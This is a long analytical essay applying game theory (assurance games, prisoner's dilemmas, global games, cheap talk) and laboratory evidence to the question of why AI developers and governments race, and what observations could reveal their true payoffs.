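All of these models show which payoffs produce which game, but none of them measures the payoffs. RAND's original gives no values for A, B, x and c. Fudenberg and Koh chose the steepness of the risk in their example so that the hazard would fall between the two cutoffs. This is a sensible way to illustrate that region, but it isn't evidence that real firms are in it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders on which readers enter their own probability of doom. As is typical of the field, readers who enter high numbers and readers who enter low ones can both find their opinions confirmed.

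The disagreement between the models is more useful than their individual results, because it comes from a few assumptions that one could in principle check. The models differ on whether a second racer adds danger, how much better it is to come first than second, how much hurrying improves the odds of coming first, and how long a developer can speed up before its rivals notice. If a second racer adds no danger and the lead is very valuable, racing is hard to avoid in almost any of these models. If the lead is worth little, or each additional racer makes disaster more likely, restraint is much easier to defend, even without much trust between racers.

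## How doubt about a rival can cause a race that few want

The models so far take a player's belief about its rival as a given number and work out what the player should do. But a player forms that belief by considering what its rival stands to gain, and the rival does the same. Belief and payoffs are therefore not independent causes. This mutual guessing can turn a small doubt about a rival's payoffs into near certainty that it will race.

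### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Its neighbours had reason to arm in response, whatever Britain intended.

Leaders make this worse when they assume that everyone can see their good intentions. A state that thinks its rival knows it is peaceful will take the rival's alarm as a sign of aggression. When the US Senate discussed the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson reminded any country that felt threatened by it of the proverb that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. An AI developer that speeds up because it considers itself the careful one may be making the same mistake if it expects its rivals to find its lead reassuring.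 Jervis thinks that British leaders made the opposite mistake when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that a race can start without any such mistake. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple version of his argument. Each player is either normal, with the payoffs of an assurance game, or bad, and a bad player always races. Neither player knows which kind the other is, and trust is the probability a player assigns to its rival being normal.

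With the payoffs used earlier for the assurance game (R=4, T=3, P=2, S=0), a normal player holds back only if it thinks there is at most a one-in-three chance that the rival is bad. Both players have to be this trusting to avoid a race. If everyone knows country A is normal, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is bad, A races because it is afraid of B. Even if B is normal, it can see that A will race, so it races too.

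A second round makes trust easier to build. Holding back in the first round is risky, but it shows the rival that the player is normal, and the two can then cooperate in the second. With the same payoffs, and counting both rounds equally, it now makes sense for a normal player to hold back even if it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival is bad. This works only if bad players race from the start, but a patient one could hold back in the first round and race in the second.

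### From a few racers to everyone

If there are only two kinds of player, a 5% chance of meeting a bad one does little harm, since it is far below the one-in-three limit. But if players differ by degrees, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that the same 5% can make everyone race. Their game is about buying weapons, but they note that the argument also applies to other coordination problems in which each player has private reasons for acting, such as bank runs.

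Mutual restraint is worth 0 to each player. A player that races pays a cost k, which only it knows, and gains a small advantage a if its rival holds back. A player that holds back while its rival races loses D. If r is the chance that the rival races, a player does better by racing when

k < (1 − r)a + rD.

Players with k below a will race whatever they expect their rival to do. Everyone else prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, so for them this is an assurance game.

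Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 10, a is 0.4, and players' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 5% of players have a cost below 0.4. But every player knows its rival has at least a 5% chance of racing, and at r = 5% racing is the better choice for anyone with a cost below 0.88, which is 11% of players. A player who reasons this far must allow for an 11% chance that its rival will race, at which racing is the better choice for 18%. The next steps give 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and then everyone. In the only equilibrium, all players race, although 95% of them would rather that nobody did.

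Whether the chain runs to the end depends on how players' costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that, for every possible cost k, the share of players with costs up to k, multiplied by D, is at least k. A player who expects everyone with lower costs to race will then race too. Evenly spread costs meet this condition whenever D is larger than the highest cost. If 5% of players had costs below 0.4 and the rest had costs between 4 and 8, the chain would stop at once, because nobody would have a cost between 0.4 and 0.88. Mutual racing would still be an equilibrium, but players could also hold back.

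Reducing the loss from falling behind can also stop the chain. If D is 7 in the example with evenly spread costs, players with costs above 7 hold back even if they are sure that their rival will race. Their restraint makes it safer for others to hold back, which starts a chain in the opposite direction. The two chains meet at the only equilibrium, where 29% of players race. Jervis gives a similar case from the 1970s, a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. Each of them might have rushed to leave for fear of being last, so the guarantee could have persuaded more of them to stay.

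The chain also requires both players to be in doubt. If everyone knew one player's cost, and it was not very low, both could hold back as long as players who race regardless were rare enough. This is more hopeful than the case of countries A and B, where the suspicion was much stronger. The chain also requires players to become more willing to race when they feel threatened. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that this happens in a bargaining game when the cost of conflict is low and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, players become less aggressive the more aggression they expect from the other side.

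### What talk can change

Baliga and Sjöström then let each player send a free public message before choosing. It is not obvious that this should help, because every player, even one about to race, wants the rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. If they all say the same thing, nobody learns anything. The messages also fail if every tough player sounds aggressive and every peaceful one sounds conciliatory, because a player who admits to being tough gives the rival a reason to race.

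They found an equilibrium in which messages do carry information. Players with the highest costs say "dove" and mean it. Players with the lowest costs also say "dove", but then race. Players in between say "hawk", because they most want to match their rival. If both players say "hawk", each learns that the other is not a player who races regardless, and both hold back. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both race.

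This works because the players in between spread doubt from the few who race to the many who would rather not. When two players have both said "dove", each knows that the other is not in this middle group. The other is either one of the few or one of the many, and if the few are rare enough, the message is worth trusting.

In the example with evenly spread costs, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give 64% sincere doves, 17% hawks and 19% insincere doves. Both players hold back in 44% of pairings, whereas without talk no player holds back. If a were small enough that only one player in a thousand would race regardless, both would hold back in 86% of pairings. As such players become rarer, the chance of a race approaches zero.

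However, a sincere dove sometimes meets an insincere one and loses D. Baliga and Sjöström show that any equilibrium in which talk does some good has this flaw, because the players most determined to race have no reason to reveal themselves. They cite Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Talk may also achieve less. In another equilibrium of the same game, both players hold back only about half the time, even when determined racers are very rare. Players can also always ignore each other's messages, in which case talk achieves nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, where both players are known to gain by racing, talk does not help.

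### When the payoffs pick the expectation

Carlsson and van Damme (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of doubt. In their model, which economists call a global game, the players face the same underlying payoffs, but each sees them with a slight error. They may have almost the same information, but neither knows exactly what the other has seen. Under certain conditions, each player then chooses the action that is risk dominant in the game it sees.

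In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant action is the better one for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Racing is therefore risk dominant when the trust threshold is above one-half. In the earlier assurance game the threshold is 2/3, so racing is risk dominant even though both players prefer mutual restraint. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* the threshold is 1/9, so restraint is risk dominant. Morris and Shin, who developed this theory further, showed that a single equilibrium can result from either large enough private differences between players or similar enough payoffs.

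Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know the payoffs exactly, but small errors in that knowledge are easy to add to their model. The trust threshold in the model is the extra prize from racing (g) divided by the shared loss from a catastrophe (c). Mutual restraint is an equilibrium once c exceeds g, but racing is risk dominant as long as c is below 2g. In the earlier example, where g was 1.6, racing is risk dominant even when c is 3, because 2g is 3.2.

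Suppose that each country's estimate of c can be up to 0.1 too high or too low, with all errors in that range equally likely. A country that estimates c at less than 1.6 will race. One that estimates it at 1.65 should hold back only if it is at least 97% sure that its rival will too. But there is a 28% chance that the rival's estimate is below 1.6, in which case it will race. So a country that estimates c at 1.65 will race as well, and countries with slightly higher estimates have to allow for that.

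Wherever the border between racing and restraint lies, a country exactly on it thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own, so it can be at most 50% sure that the rival will hold back. That is enough for the country to hold back too only if c is at least twice g, so the border keeps rising until it is close to 3.2.

Small errors can rule out restraint in the RAND model, but they cannot rule out mutual racing, which remains an equilibrium even when c is far above 3.2. The chain of racing starts from countries that would race whatever their rival did. A chain of restraint would have to start from countries that would hold back whatever their rival did, and the model has none, because a country facing a racing rival always gains g by racing too, however large c is.

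This changes if a second racer adds to the danger. If it raises the danger by half, restraint is the better choice even against a racing rival once c is above 3.2. Chains then run from both ends and meet when c is about 2.1, so countries would race below that value and hold back above it. In the main case of the model by Roussel and colleagues, with two equally capable states, the chains would meet when C, the badness of an uncontrolled ASI, is a little under 3, far below the 8.9 at which pausing becomes dominant.

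### Objections to the chain

One objection is that real decision-makers do not reason through so many steps. The weapons example takes eight. In the version of RAND's model with errors of up to 0.1, ten steps only move the border from 1.6 to about 2.3, so a country that estimated c at 3 would need many more steps before the chain gave it a reason to race. It seems doubtful that anyone actually thinks this way. But a government that stops after two or three steps still has to guess what its rival will do. If it has no idea and assumes a 50% chance that the rival will race, it will race whenever c is below 3.2. Doubt may therefore still lead to a race even if governments do not reason through the whole chain.

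The chain also depends on what the players know in common. If both countries read the same reliable assessment that put c at 3, and each knew that the other had read it, neither would worry that its rival had seen a number below 1.6. Restraint would be possible again, as in RAND's original model. Baliga and Sjöström note that a precise enough public signal can bring back several equilibria in models of this type. Such a signal would do less in their own model, where players doubt each other's motives, because two governments might agree completely about the danger of ASI and still suspect each other of wanting to win regardless.

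Players may also learn from experience. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study players who meet repeatedly, take turns moving first, and sometimes mistake a rival's restraint for racing. If both players can see when this happens, two normal players eventually settle on restraint, because the one that held back understands why its rival reacted badly and keeps holding back until the rival sees its choice correctly.

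If the mistake is private, two normal players can end up racing forever. Suppose the payoffs are those of the assurance game above, each player initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is bad, and 5% of restrained moves look like racing. Player 1 holds back, but player 2 thinks it raced and now puts the chance that player 1 is bad at 69%. A player moving first will hold back only if it puts the chance that the other is bad below 47%, so player 2 races on its turn. Player 1 does not know about the mistake. It considers that one of them may have misread the other, but still puts the chance that player 2 is bad at 53%, so it races too. After that, neither learns anything more, because a normal player and a bad one would now behave the same way.

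Kydd expected such tragedies to make up a small share of conflicts, especially as states became better informed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree, at least for players who remember only each other's latest move. Mistakes become rarer as information improves, but each one does more damage. If only 1% of restrained moves looked like racing, one such move would raise player 2's suspicion from 10% to 92%. The conflicts in this version eventually end, but the share of time the players spend in conflict does not fall to zero, however rare mistakes become.

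The players in these models play many rounds but care only about the current one. AI developers probably care more about the future, which could make them more willing to risk restraint to learn about a rival. But they may have few rounds in which to learn.

### Who has to want the race

A race can therefore rest on belief for most participants and on payoffs for a few. In the weapons example, 5% of players race because it is their best choice whatever the rival does, and the other 95% race because they think the rival might. If two players are drawn at random, there is a 90% chance that neither belongs to the 5%, but both race because neither can rule out that the other does. Both could truthfully say that they would stop if they were sure the other would. In the AI race, a government that valued military superiority for its own sake could cause others to race in this way, and so could a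 company that thought the danger was negligible.

A small change in payoffs can therefore have a large effect on beliefs. In the weapons example, a penalty of 0.4 on anyone who races against a restrained rival would mean that no player gained by racing whatever their rival did. The penalty would hardly change the payoffs of most players, whose costs of racing are up to twenty times as large, but it would remove the starting point of the chain. Mutual restraint would become an equilibrium again, but mutual racing would remain one too, so the players would still need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

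## What observations would tell the two games apart

We can learn very little about why two companies race by watching them do it, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. The matrices set out at the start differ only in T, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival. While both companies race, neither receives T or the mutual-restraint payoff R, so their conduct does not show which is larger. Economists call it an identification problem when two explanations predict the same data.

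Observing more racing would not distinguish the two games, because a company that doubles its spending to match a rival is still choosing only between P and S. To learn whether the company prefers R or T, an observer needs either a case in which the rival held back or good evidence of how the company ranks the outcomes. This preference may also differ between companies.

Some evidence fits both games even though it seems to settle which one is being played. For example, either game can produce restraint that depends on the rival's restraint, promises to slow down, and calls for common rules.

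### Conditional restraint

A company that holds back as long as its rivals do may be playing an assurance game, or it may be in a prisoner's dilemma that it expects to play many times. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) gives an example of the repeated game. In each round, a player gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if only it holds back, 4 if only it races and 2 if both race. After each round, there is a 60% chance of another. Each player chooses one policy for the whole game, either to race in every round or to hold back until the rival races and then race forever.

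The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so two players who restrain conditionally earn 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. A player who always races against a conditional one earns 4 in the first round and an expected 3 afterwards. The row player's totals are:

| | Rival restrains conditionally | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain conditionally | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always race | 7 | 5 |

This is an assurance game with a trust threshold of 2/3, although each round is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold falls to 1/9 if the chance of another round is 90%, and permanent racing becomes dominant again if that chance is below 50%.

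Skyrms traces the argument to Hobbes, whose answer to a "Foole" with no wish to keep agreements was that nobody would cooperate with him afterwards. But that gives the Foole a reason to cooperate only if he believes the others are not fools too, so repetition replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a problem of trust. Both explanations of the AI race could then be partly right. A company would still gain by racing in any one round, but its expectations about the others would decide which policy it adopts.

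To tell which game a single round is, an observer would have to see what a company does when its rival cannot respond. In a true assurance game, a company that trusts its rival to hold back does the same, even in the last round or when it could race in secret. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it races in both situations. Outsiders are least likely to see these moments.

Racing is also hard to interpret in a repeated game. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that patient players can rationally either cooperate or defect, and that most people will not necessarily cooperate just because an equilibrium allows it. Two companies that race may therefore have had a workable policy of restraint available.

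### Promises to slow down

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise of restraint shows nothing about whether the speaker is in an assurance game, even when both players prefer mutual restraint. His example is a stag hunt with two hunters. A hunter who goes for stag earns 9 if the other does too and 0 if the other hunts rabbits. A hunter who goes for rabbits earns 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other also hunts rabbits.

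A hunter who plans to catch rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 otherwise. So every hunter wants the other to hunt stag, and will promise to hunt stag himself whatever he intends. With these payoffs he should hunt stag only if he is at least 7/8 sure that his partner will, so it is a serious problem that his partner's promise is uninformative.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise of restraint has neither property in a prisoner's dilemma, while in Aumann's stag hunt it is self-committing but not self-signaling. A listener who knew the speaker's payoffs could use this difference, but one who is trying to work out the payoffs can't, because the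 promise sounds the same in both games.

Aumann's argument applies whenever T is greater than P, because a player who intends to race then gains from the rival's restraint. In RAND's model, whether or not the game is a prisoner's dilemma, T exceeds P by g, the extra prize a country can expect from racing. The argument would fail only if a rival's progress made no difference to a racing company, which seems unlikely where companies compete for the same customers.

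Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker has already decided what to do, but that "matters are rather unclear" if the speaker decides after making the promise (quoted in Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000). A company that promises caution after ordering the chips for its next training run is closer to the speaker who has already decided. In laboratory tests, Charness found that most players promised restraint in both games but usually kept the promise only in the stag hunt, so whether players keep their promises is better evidence of which game they are playing than whether they make them.

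An offer to slow down if others do is no more reliable. Farrell and Rabin imagine two competing producers, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each cooperates until the other cheats, and cares enough about future profits, neither gains by cheating. But a producer that intends to cheat would make the same offer, because it would earn more for one period while the other cuts back. The offer would be more believable if breaking the agreement left the cheater much worse off than if it had never agreed. So a developer that accepts a heavy penalty for breaking its word gives better evidence of its intentions than one that only promises.

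### Calls for common rules

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

A rule that binds every company replaces P, where all of them race, with R, where all of them slow down. Companies prefer R to P in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, so they have reason to ask for such a rule in either game. A sincere request is evidence against deadlock, in which they prefer P to R, but it does not show whether the company would slow down without the rule.

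A leader may also make the request to keep its lead. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, as in the RAND example, and that the leader has an 80% chance of winning if a rule keeps everyone at a slow pace but a 60% chance if everyone races. Its expected payoff is 8.4 under the rule and 6.8 in the race, so it would support the rule even if it thought AI posed no danger.

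A leader can want both safety and its lead, and may not know which it wants more. The kind of rule it supports probably reveals more about its motives than its support for rules in general. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader slows down and lets the other firm draw level. A leader concerned mainly with safety could accept a rule that worked this way, while one that wanted to stay ahead would prefer a rule that froze everyone's position. This evidence is imperfect, since a leader might also refuse to let a rival catch up because it thought the rival reckless.

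### Observations that separate the games

The more useful observations come from situations where R and T affect the decision. The table gives the simplest prediction for a company that plays each game once.

| Observation | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| A rival verifiably holds back | Slows down too, if it expects this to last | Keeps racing |
| The company learns that its rival is not racing | Slows down or stops | Keeps racing |
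| No rival is near | Invests at a careful pace | Invests as if it had a close rival |
| Someone offers to verify what the rival is doing | Will pay for it | Has no use for it |
| The company's lead grows | Eases off | Keeps racing |
| The company's lead shrinks | Speeds up | Keeps racing, with no change |
| Decision-makers rank the four outcomes | Mutual restraint comes first | Racing against a restrained rival comes first |

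**Conduct after a rival's verified restraint** gives the most direct comparison of R and T, but a company may keep racing because it expects that restraint to end soon or because other rivals are still racing. It may also slow down in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because it fears retaliation.

**Learning that the rival is not racing.** If the rival has no programme, or cannot build one, there is no bargain to protect, so a company that slows down is probably not doing so to avoid retaliation. But it may have concluded that it can win at a slower pace, which would also be sensible in a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing to race is better evidence for the payoff explanation, provided that the company believes the news. Even then, an organisation with staff, contracts and half-finished buildings may carry on out of inertia, or because it has started to worry about another rival.

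**Investment when no rival is near.** A company that hurries when no rival is close probably wants the prize for its own sake, though it might also fear a competitor that does not exist yet, especially if newcomers can copy its work cheaply. Slow investment is harder to interpret, since a company without competitors may be cautious or merely complacent. In RAND's terms, g shrinks when racing hardly improves the chance of winning, and a prisoner's dilemma between close rivals can become an assurance game when they are far apart. A company's behavior without close rivals may therefore be weak evidence of its payoffs in a close race.

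**Demand for verification.** In the first section's assurance game, a player who thinks its rival is 50% likely to show restraint will race, for an expected payoff of 2.5. If it could learn the rival's choice before making its own, it would match that choice and expect 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so it would give up as much as 0.5 for the information. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would give up nothing, because it would race whatever it learned.

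A company might pay for inspections because it wants to see a competitor's secrets. Its willingness to let inspectors into its own laboratories is better evidence that it prefers mutual restraint, although a government with the same preference may refuse inspections to protect military secrets. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, such as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, also want verification because they need to catch cheating early. Paying for verification is therefore evidence against a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but not against a repeated one.

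The precision of monitoring that a player demands might help separate those two cases. In the simulations in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), random errors made cooperation collapse sharply in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but decline only gradually in a stag hunt. A company that accepts rough monitoring may therefore be more likely to be in an assurance game, such as a stag hunt. However, that stag hunt had a mild penalty for misplaced trust, since a player who cooperated alone got 1 and a player got 2 when both defected. A government that expected to lose a war if deceived would want precise monitoring in either game.

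**Changes in the lead.** A company that races from fear should ease off as its lead grows, because a larger lead raises S, which lowers the trust threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company would keep racing whatever the gap. But a company that speeds up when it falls behind is not necessarily afraid. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports this reaction in a game where unsafe development has the higher payoff in every round, whoever is ahead.

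A leader's actions are somewhat more informative, though a leader who wants to pace may still race for a while. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger is high enough that racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but a leader that starts above the safety threshold still does best to race a little further, then pause while its rival and safety research catch up. A real leader may also not know how large its lead is.

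**Rankings of the four outcomes.** Asking decision-makers to rank the outcomes seems the easiest method. The question has to include all four, because planners can easily leave out mutual restraint, as the British memorandum on the Seistan railway shows. It also has to state that the rival's restraint is certain and lasting, or people's distrust of the rival will affect their rankings. Someone who answers "We can't stop, because they won't" is giving an estimate of p, which doesn't show whether they prefer R or T.

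Aumann's argument also applies to what companies say about their preferences, because a company that wants its rivals to slow down has reason to say in public that it ranks mutual restraint first. Private records from the time of the decision are better evidence. Historians have such records for some past arms races, but few outsiders have them for the AI race. Profit estimates cannot replace them, because people care about more than money. Farrell and Rabin note that people in experiments with moderate stakes often treat a prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game, apparently because they like to return cooperation.

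### A six-month pause

Suppose company A stops training more capable models for six months. Outside inspectors confirm that the pause covers both its internal and its public models. Company B is two months behind A, and no other company is close.

At first B's conduct doesn't distinguish the two games, because a company that is behind has reason to catch up in both. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader that slows down, a rival that will pace after catching up looks the same until then as one that will always race. A rival that wants to pace even has a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow one.

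In the six-month case, B draws level with A at the end of the second month. The remaining four months are more revealing.

| B's situation | Months 3 to 6 | If A extends its pause |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, B trusts A to continue | Stays level with A | Stays level |
| Assurance game, B doubts that A will continue | Pulls ahead | May slow down |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, B fears retaliation | Stays level where A can see it, but may advance in secret | The same |
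| One-off prisoner's dilemma | Pulls ahead | Keeps going |
| Deadlock | Pulls ahead | Keeps going |

In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, B races and is four months ahead when the pause ends. In the assurance game, B would rather join a lasting pause, but inspectors can confirm only what A is doing now. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will resume racing in month seven and not stop, its trust in A is below the threshold of 2/3. B then races out of distrust, though an observer could easily think it was racing out of greed.

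A could make the test more informative. If A extended its pause, a doubtful B in an assurance game would have more reason to trust A. If A could prove that it would hold back whatever B did, B would no longer need to fear retaliation. A company that had held back only for that reason would then start to race, while one in an assurance game would keep holding back. This would be risky for A, which would end up with S if B turned out to be in a prisoner's dilemma. A safer step would be to offer an agreement that someone could enforce on both companies. B should accept it in a prisoner's dilemma, because R is above P, and refuse it in deadlock.

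Other factors could make the result misleading. If B started eight months behind, it could race for the whole pause in either game, so the pause has to last longer than the gap. If a third company kept racing, B might be responding to that company instead. B might also slow down because it ran short of chips or a training run failed. An observer could check whether B speeds up again when A does, since a chip shortage would be unlikely to end on the same day as A's pause.

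If B stops, that is stronger evidence for an assurance game than B pulling ahead is for a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks the two games are equally likely. In an assurance game, the observer expects B to stop once it is level in only 40% of cases, because doubt about A will often keep it going. In a prisoner's dilemma, the figure is 10%, because B might stop after a setback of its own or out of fear of retaliation. If B stops, the probability of an assurance game rises from 50% to 80%, but if B pulls ahead, the probability of a prisoner's dilemma rises only to 60%. One rival that slowed down after a verified pause would therefore be fairly strong evidence that trust matters, while several rivals would have to keep going to provide equally strong evidence that it doesn't.

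## Laboratory experiments and simulated races

An AI company's payoffs are private and disputed, but an experimenter can choose the payoffs of a game and pay people accordingly. We then know whether the players are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Such experiments can show how often people race when all of them would rather not, and what gets them to stop, but they can't show which game OpenAI or the Chinese government is in.

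### Large groups slide to the worst outcome

The best-known result comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Vincent Crawford describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, then learned only the lowest level anyone had chosen. Each student earned 60 cents for the round, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

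If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got 10 cents, and a student who chose 1 got 70 cents whatever the others did. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone prefers the one at 7. This is an assurance game with more players and more choices, in which high effort corresponds to restraint.

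The students' choices varied widely in the first round and then fell, and by the tenth round 72% chose 1, the lowest effort level. The experimenters next made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7. Immediately 84% of the students chose it, and by the fifth round 96% did. After the experimenters restored the cost of effort, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The period of almost complete cooperation had not created enough trust for cooperation to continue under the original payoffs.

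Group size probably explains much of this. Suppose a student considers only levels 7 and 1. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1, so the student should choose 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will. A student with one partner therefore needs to be 50% sure that the partner will choose 7, while a student in a group with 14 others who decide independently needs to be about 95% sure of each of them. When the same students played in fixed pairs, most pairs eventually reached 7. Crawford notes that these pairs were the only groups in which students seemed to use their choices to influence what others would do next.

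Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran a version with groups of nine in which pay depended on the median effort, so one careless player could not ruin the round for everyone else. Each group settled at about the median effort of its first round and stayed there.

Which version is closer to the AI race depends on where the danger comes from. In RAND's model, a single racer is enough to bring the full shared harm of a catastrophe, so the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone, as the lowest effort did for the students. Each additional developer raises the trust that all the others need. If the danger depended more on the typical developer's caution, early habits would matter more than the occasional defector. Two rival governments are at least comparable to the student pairs, although the students had several chances to recover from a bad round quickly and with little loss.

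In a later version, players had to bid for the right to take part in the median game, and every group then reached the best equilibrium. Presumably a player who pays a high price expects a good result, and everyone can see that the others have paid too. A developer that accepts an expensive safety commitment may reassure its rivals in a similar way.

The trust threshold does not predict everything players do. In 2001, Battalio, van Huyck and Samuelson compared three stag hunts with the same 80% threshold. In each, mutual restraint paid 45 and restraint against a racer paid 0.

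| Game | Racing against restraint (T) | Mutual racing (P) | Gain from racing against a racer (P−S) | Gain from restraint with a restrained rival (R−T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large differences | 35 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Medium differences | 40 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Small differences | 42 | 12 | 12 | 3 |

A player who simply maximised expected pay would behave identically in all three games. In the experiments, people moved towards mutual racing more reliably when the differences in pay were large, while mutual restraint survived more often when they were small. People seem to learn the safe response faster when mistakes cost more. This is discouraging for governments that regard falling behind as a matter of survival, since they would learn fastest from losses caused by misplaced trust.

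### What messages can do

Players in these games could not talk. In 1992 Russell Cooper and three other economists let players send a nonbinding message about their intended choice. The cautious choice paid 800 points whatever the partner did, and the bold one paid 1,000 if the partner was also bold and nothing otherwise. Without messages, both players almost always made the cautious choice. When one player in each pair could send a message, both made the bold choice in about half of the pairs, and when both could, they did so in about nine in ten.

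That game favors communication, because a player who intends to be cautious gets 800 whatever the other player does and so has no reason to mislead anyone. Aumann's argument against promises applies only where a racer gains from the other side's restraint. Two experiments tested the argument directly, with somewhat different results.

Charness found that one player's message was effective even in a game that met Aumann's condition, as long as the player sent it before choosing. It was less effective when sent after the choice, which fits Farrell's suggestion about when Aumann's criticism is compelling. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) compared a game in which the cautious player was indifferent to the partner's choice with one that met Aumann's condition, in which the cautious player was not indifferent. Messages moved players towards the better equilibrium, but less so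 in the second game. Clark, Kay and Sefton read this as support for Aumann, who expected agreements to be more fragile there.

Talk helps, but how much it helps depends on the payoffs and on whether players talk before they commit. Messages worked best in experiments where players did not gain from a rival's restraint and had not already committed themselves. Each AI company gains from a rival's restraint, and by the time an executive makes a public promise, the company has usually committed itself to chips and data centres years ahead.

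### Repeated dilemmas

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, restraint is never the better choice, however much the players trust each other. But the repeated version can turn into an assurance game between policies, as in Skyrms's example. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of experiments on repeated dilemmas suggests that real players treat it as one. People cooperate little when restraint is not an equilibrium. When it is, they still often fail to cooperate, especially if conditional restraint requires a lot of trust. The evidence implies that cooperation would be much more common in Skyrms's game with a 90% chance of another round than with a 60% chance, although mutual restraint is an equilibrium in both cases.

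The survey also found that racing every time and copying the other player's last move are among the most common policies, and that people's general willingness to take risks only weakly predicts which policy they adopt.

This evidence partly supports both explanations. The payoffs and how long the players expect to keep interacting determine whether cooperation is possible, and the players' expectations about each other then strongly influence whether it happens.

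### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the laboratory study that comes closest to the AI race itself. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, whose earlier simulations defined the dilemma zone, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 completed the experiment and 338 are in the main analysis. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African.

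Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. In every round, both chose either SAFE, which moved their company forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner who had chosen UNSAFE in any round risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% that the experimenters set for each pair.

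Whatever the rival did, an unsafe move paid 1.4 units more than a safe one in that round. That is less than 3 pence, and the £2 prize matters far more. If we ignore strategies that respond to the rival, the experimenters' formulas give the expected totals for a player who is always safe or always unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Whole race | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices observed |
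|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game | 0.68 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game | 0.03 | 56% |

Behavior hardly changed between these versions, although the payoffs changed greatly. At 90%, a player should play safe even if the rival is almost certain to play unsafe, yet most choices were unsafe. The results did not support the experimenters' preregistered prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%. They also did not support the prediction that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how safely they played. The experimenters added the 10% version later. Unsafe play was somewhat more common there in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant in regressions that covered the second round onwards and adjusted for other characteristics.

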